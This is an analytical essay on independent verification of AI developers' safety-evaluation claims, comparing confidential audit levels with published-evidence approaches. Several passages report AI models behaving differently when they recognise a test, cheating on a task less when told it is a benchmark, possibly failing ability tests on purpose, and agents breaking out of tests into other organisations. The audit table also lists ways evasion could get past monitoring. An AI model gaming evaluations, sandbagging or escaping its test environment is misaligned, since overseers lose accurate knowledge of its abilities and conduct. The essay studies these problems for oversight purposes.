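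This assumes that committees rarely go silent for innocent reasons. If a fifth of the reviews that would have confirmed the result also lapsed because the money ran out or a member fell ill, the public's belief should fall only to about 60%. A committee that is running late should say why, so that readers don't wrongly suspect the developer.

If nobody announces the reviews, readers can't tell a suppressed review from one that never took place. Suppose developers submit one claim in ten for review. A reader who sees no finding should then lower their belief in a claim only from 80% to 79%, so a developer loses almost no credibility by withholding a bad result. Anthropic could have done this in October with the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Some readers may even assume a review took place when it didn't, as the FDA did when it assumed that Merck's Alzheimer's trial had a monitoring committee.

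*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model to an outside auditor at least a week before release, and that the auditor commit to publishing the results at launch. The launch is then a public deadline. A week is short for regrading 2,000 answers, but the same commitment would work with a longer period. This arrangement wouldn't expose a developer that never submitted a model, although not submitting would start to look odd once most of its competitors were doing so.

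The same reasoning applies to missing records inside a review. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as they do under existing auditing standards. If the invented developer won't show its server bills, the committee should treat the refusal as evidence that there were more runs, and let the developer dispute this before an arbitrator.

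### The case for checking in private

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for confidential assurance. They argue that much of what developers keep secret would need expert interpretation even if it were public. A company's own staff face commercial pressure and can talk one another out of their doubts. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers, so they could do the same for safety. Customers, insurers and governments could then rely on one shared assessment instead of each investigating the company.

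Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, and so have a stake in the idea. But the paper is careful about how much an audit can show. It divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could largely rule out | What could still get past them | Rough cost |
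|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with one system and a little private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and selective reporting in the areas examined | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
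| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous access, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, even by a rich and determined company | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

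The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 its authors thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, though they called both dates uncertain.

A verification committee would resemble an AAL-2 audit of one test. It would repeat some of the developer's work and look for selective reporting, but it wouldn't spend months studying the company. It might therefore be very good at catching honest mistakes but poor at catching fraud. Suppose it confirms 5% of mistakenly false claims and 80% of deliberately false ones. If one false claim in ten is fraudulent, a confirmation should raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 80% to 97%. If half are fraudulent, it should raise that confidence to only 89%. Two readers with the same opinion of the committee can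 therefore reasonably disagree about its finding because one trusts the developer less.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In her September essay, Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard questions. She calls the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent", and adds that this is generous. For example, companies report scores on tests of alignment, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. No company has made public claims that cover all the important questions, so even perfect checking of claims would leave much of the risk unexamined.

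Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence than grade what companies already say. The outsiders would think of ways the danger might arise, devise creative tests for each, and publish as much of the evidence as they could.

She expects several benefits. Rival companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, since a friendly evaluator is easier to tell from a demanding one when reports include evidence as well as a verdict. Published evidence helps readers estimate how often an evaluator would confirm something false, which is the rate used in the earlier calculation.

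In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra mentions that she has done confidential work herself, running the process behind METR's report on four companies. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face described its methods but not its prompts or code, yet she says a careful reader's interpretation of it would be about as good as her own. METR's November assessment of Anthropic didn't meet that standard because most of its best evidence was redacted.

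### Where the two sides differ

Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra less than it appears, since both want outsiders to have deep access and both accept some redaction. Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, while Cotra complains that nobody has the shared understanding needed to write them. Three of the paper's listed authors are Cotra's colleagues at METR.

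Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra about what to do in the meantime. They would start auditing now and let the standards improve with practice. Boards and sometimes regulators would get full reports, and the public would get shorter ones. Cotra thinks that when the evidence is ambiguous, even an expert's private judgement gives the public too little to reason with.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and suggests the two may need quite different skills. When the committee counts successes in 2,000 transcripts, it is generating a fact. Competent graders should get nearly the same number, and nobody can publish the transcripts, so Cotra's argument has little force against the count. It has much more force against the committee's opinion that the model is below a safety threshold, because another five experts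 might read the same file and disagree.

METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. Only someone with private access could have learned that "not yet by a factor of 2" described an estimate of 1.97. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it. Mowshowitz says METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Those people had some public data, but part of the change must have come from trusting METR's judgement. Cotra thinks readers shouldn't have to rely on that kind of trust for this kind of question.

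A better test would be to give the same confidential file to four separate teams and compare their answers claim by claim. If the teams agreed about the grading but not about the danger, a committee should issue a verdict on the grading and report only a range of opinion on the danger. If they agreed about both, Cotra's objection would be weaker, though four teams with the same training could make the same mistake.

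*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* offers a compromise in which the company would publish its risk report, redacted under a public policy, and named experts without conflicts of interest would say whether the redactions removed key evidence. This would give Cotra much of what she wants when the redactions cover commercial secrets, but not when they cover a weapons transcript, because the key evidence is the part that has to stay secret.

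### What an honest committee still can't establish

Suppose a committee has no reason to please anyone and makes very few errors, so its confirmation raises belief in the 2,000 failures from 80% to 99%. Suppose also that a model has a 70% chance of being safe if it really fails this test, and a 30% chance if the claim of failure is false. The confirmation then raises belief that the model is safe from 62% to only 69%. No amount of further checking could raise it above 70%, because the remaining doubt is about whether failing the test means the model is safe.

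*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. Failure on a narrow weapons test can have the opposite effect, leading people to underestimate what a model can do.

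In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can prove a model has an ability, but that failing the test is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. They describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A committee checking the first test would have correctly confirmed the 5% figure, but that figure would have badly misled readers about the danger.

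Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests of misuse could work in principle, if the testers were better than any attacker at getting dangerous help out of the model. That is a more modest goal than finding everything the model can do, but they thought the tests of 2024 fell well short of it.

How much the public should believe a finding depends partly on whether the model behaved normally during the evaluation, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could look harmless in testing and behave differently once people are using it. Recent evidence shows that recognising a test affects behaviour, but not always in the expected direction.

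*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed its performance in the opposite direction.

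In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a committee that read only transcripts containing the extra line would get far too good an impression of Fable 5.2.

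Developers don't yet know how much evaluation results change when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic reported that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

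Most of this evidence is about conduct, whereas the invented developer tested an ability. In a test of ability, a model might fail on purpose. Extra training might make it show what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of correct answers, which people can't supply for a threat that nobody has thought of. The committee could rerun some questions with the signs of a test removed and report any change. Finding no change would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

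Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Changes to a system's instructions, filters, memory or tools may make it more dangerous, even if the developer leaves the model itself alone. The developer may also have a riskier model that the committee never saw, perhaps one that only its staff use.

A committee's finding should name the exact version and settings it covers, and lapse when the developer makes a material change. There is no agreed definition of a material change for AI. The finding should also expire on a set date, even if the developer changes nothing, because outsiders will keep finding better ways to use the same model. If there is a 10% chance each month of a change that matters, a six-month-old finding has about a 53% chance of still applying.

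### False reassurance or no outside check

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

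A lax committee does the most harm when people think it is strict. Suppose readers believe that it confirms 5% of false claims, but it actually confirms 60%. They will think a confirmed claim has about a 1 in 70 chance of being false, when the real chance is 1 in 7. Readers who know that the committee is lax can give its confirmations less weight, which is a good reason to publish its record of refusals and its results on practice files.

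Having no committee also has dangers. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that when AI systems broke out of their tests and into other organisations this summer, nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That is a little too strong, since some of the breached companies made their own disclosures. But a grading error has no victim to report it. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect evaluations are far better than making policy with no evidence. This seems right as long as policymakers know how imperfect the evaluations are.

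*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach, arguing that companies should have to prove their work safe, whereas evaluators let them continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. A committee does put the burden of proof on the developer for one claim, because the developer has to support what it registered and fails if the evidence is too thin. But the developer can still release the model, so the objection still mostly applies wherever the law doesn't require proof of safety first.

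Whether a fallible committee is better than none depends largely on what people do with its findings. Suppose again that 20 of 100 claims are false, and that the committee confirms 30% of false claims. If developers would otherwise keep strong safeguards on all 100 models, and a confirmation lets them remove those safeguards, the committee exposes the public to six models that need them. If developers would otherwise release all 100 models without strong safeguards, and a refusal makes them add some, the same committee protects the public from 14 dangerous models.

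A committee's refusal to confirm a result might not achieve much currently. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so they did nothing in at most 86% of cases. Still, if developers advertise confirmations and ignore refusals, a committee will tend to remove precautions and rarely add any.

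A safer rule would let a refusal trigger extra precautions but never let a confirmation remove existing ones. Developers would then have less reason to take part, because passing a review wouldn't save them the cost of safeguards. They could still use a good finding to win cautious customers or get cheaper insurance. The invented developer, for example, could tell a hospital that the committee had confirmed its 2,000 failures, but would still have to keep its filters for weapons questions on.
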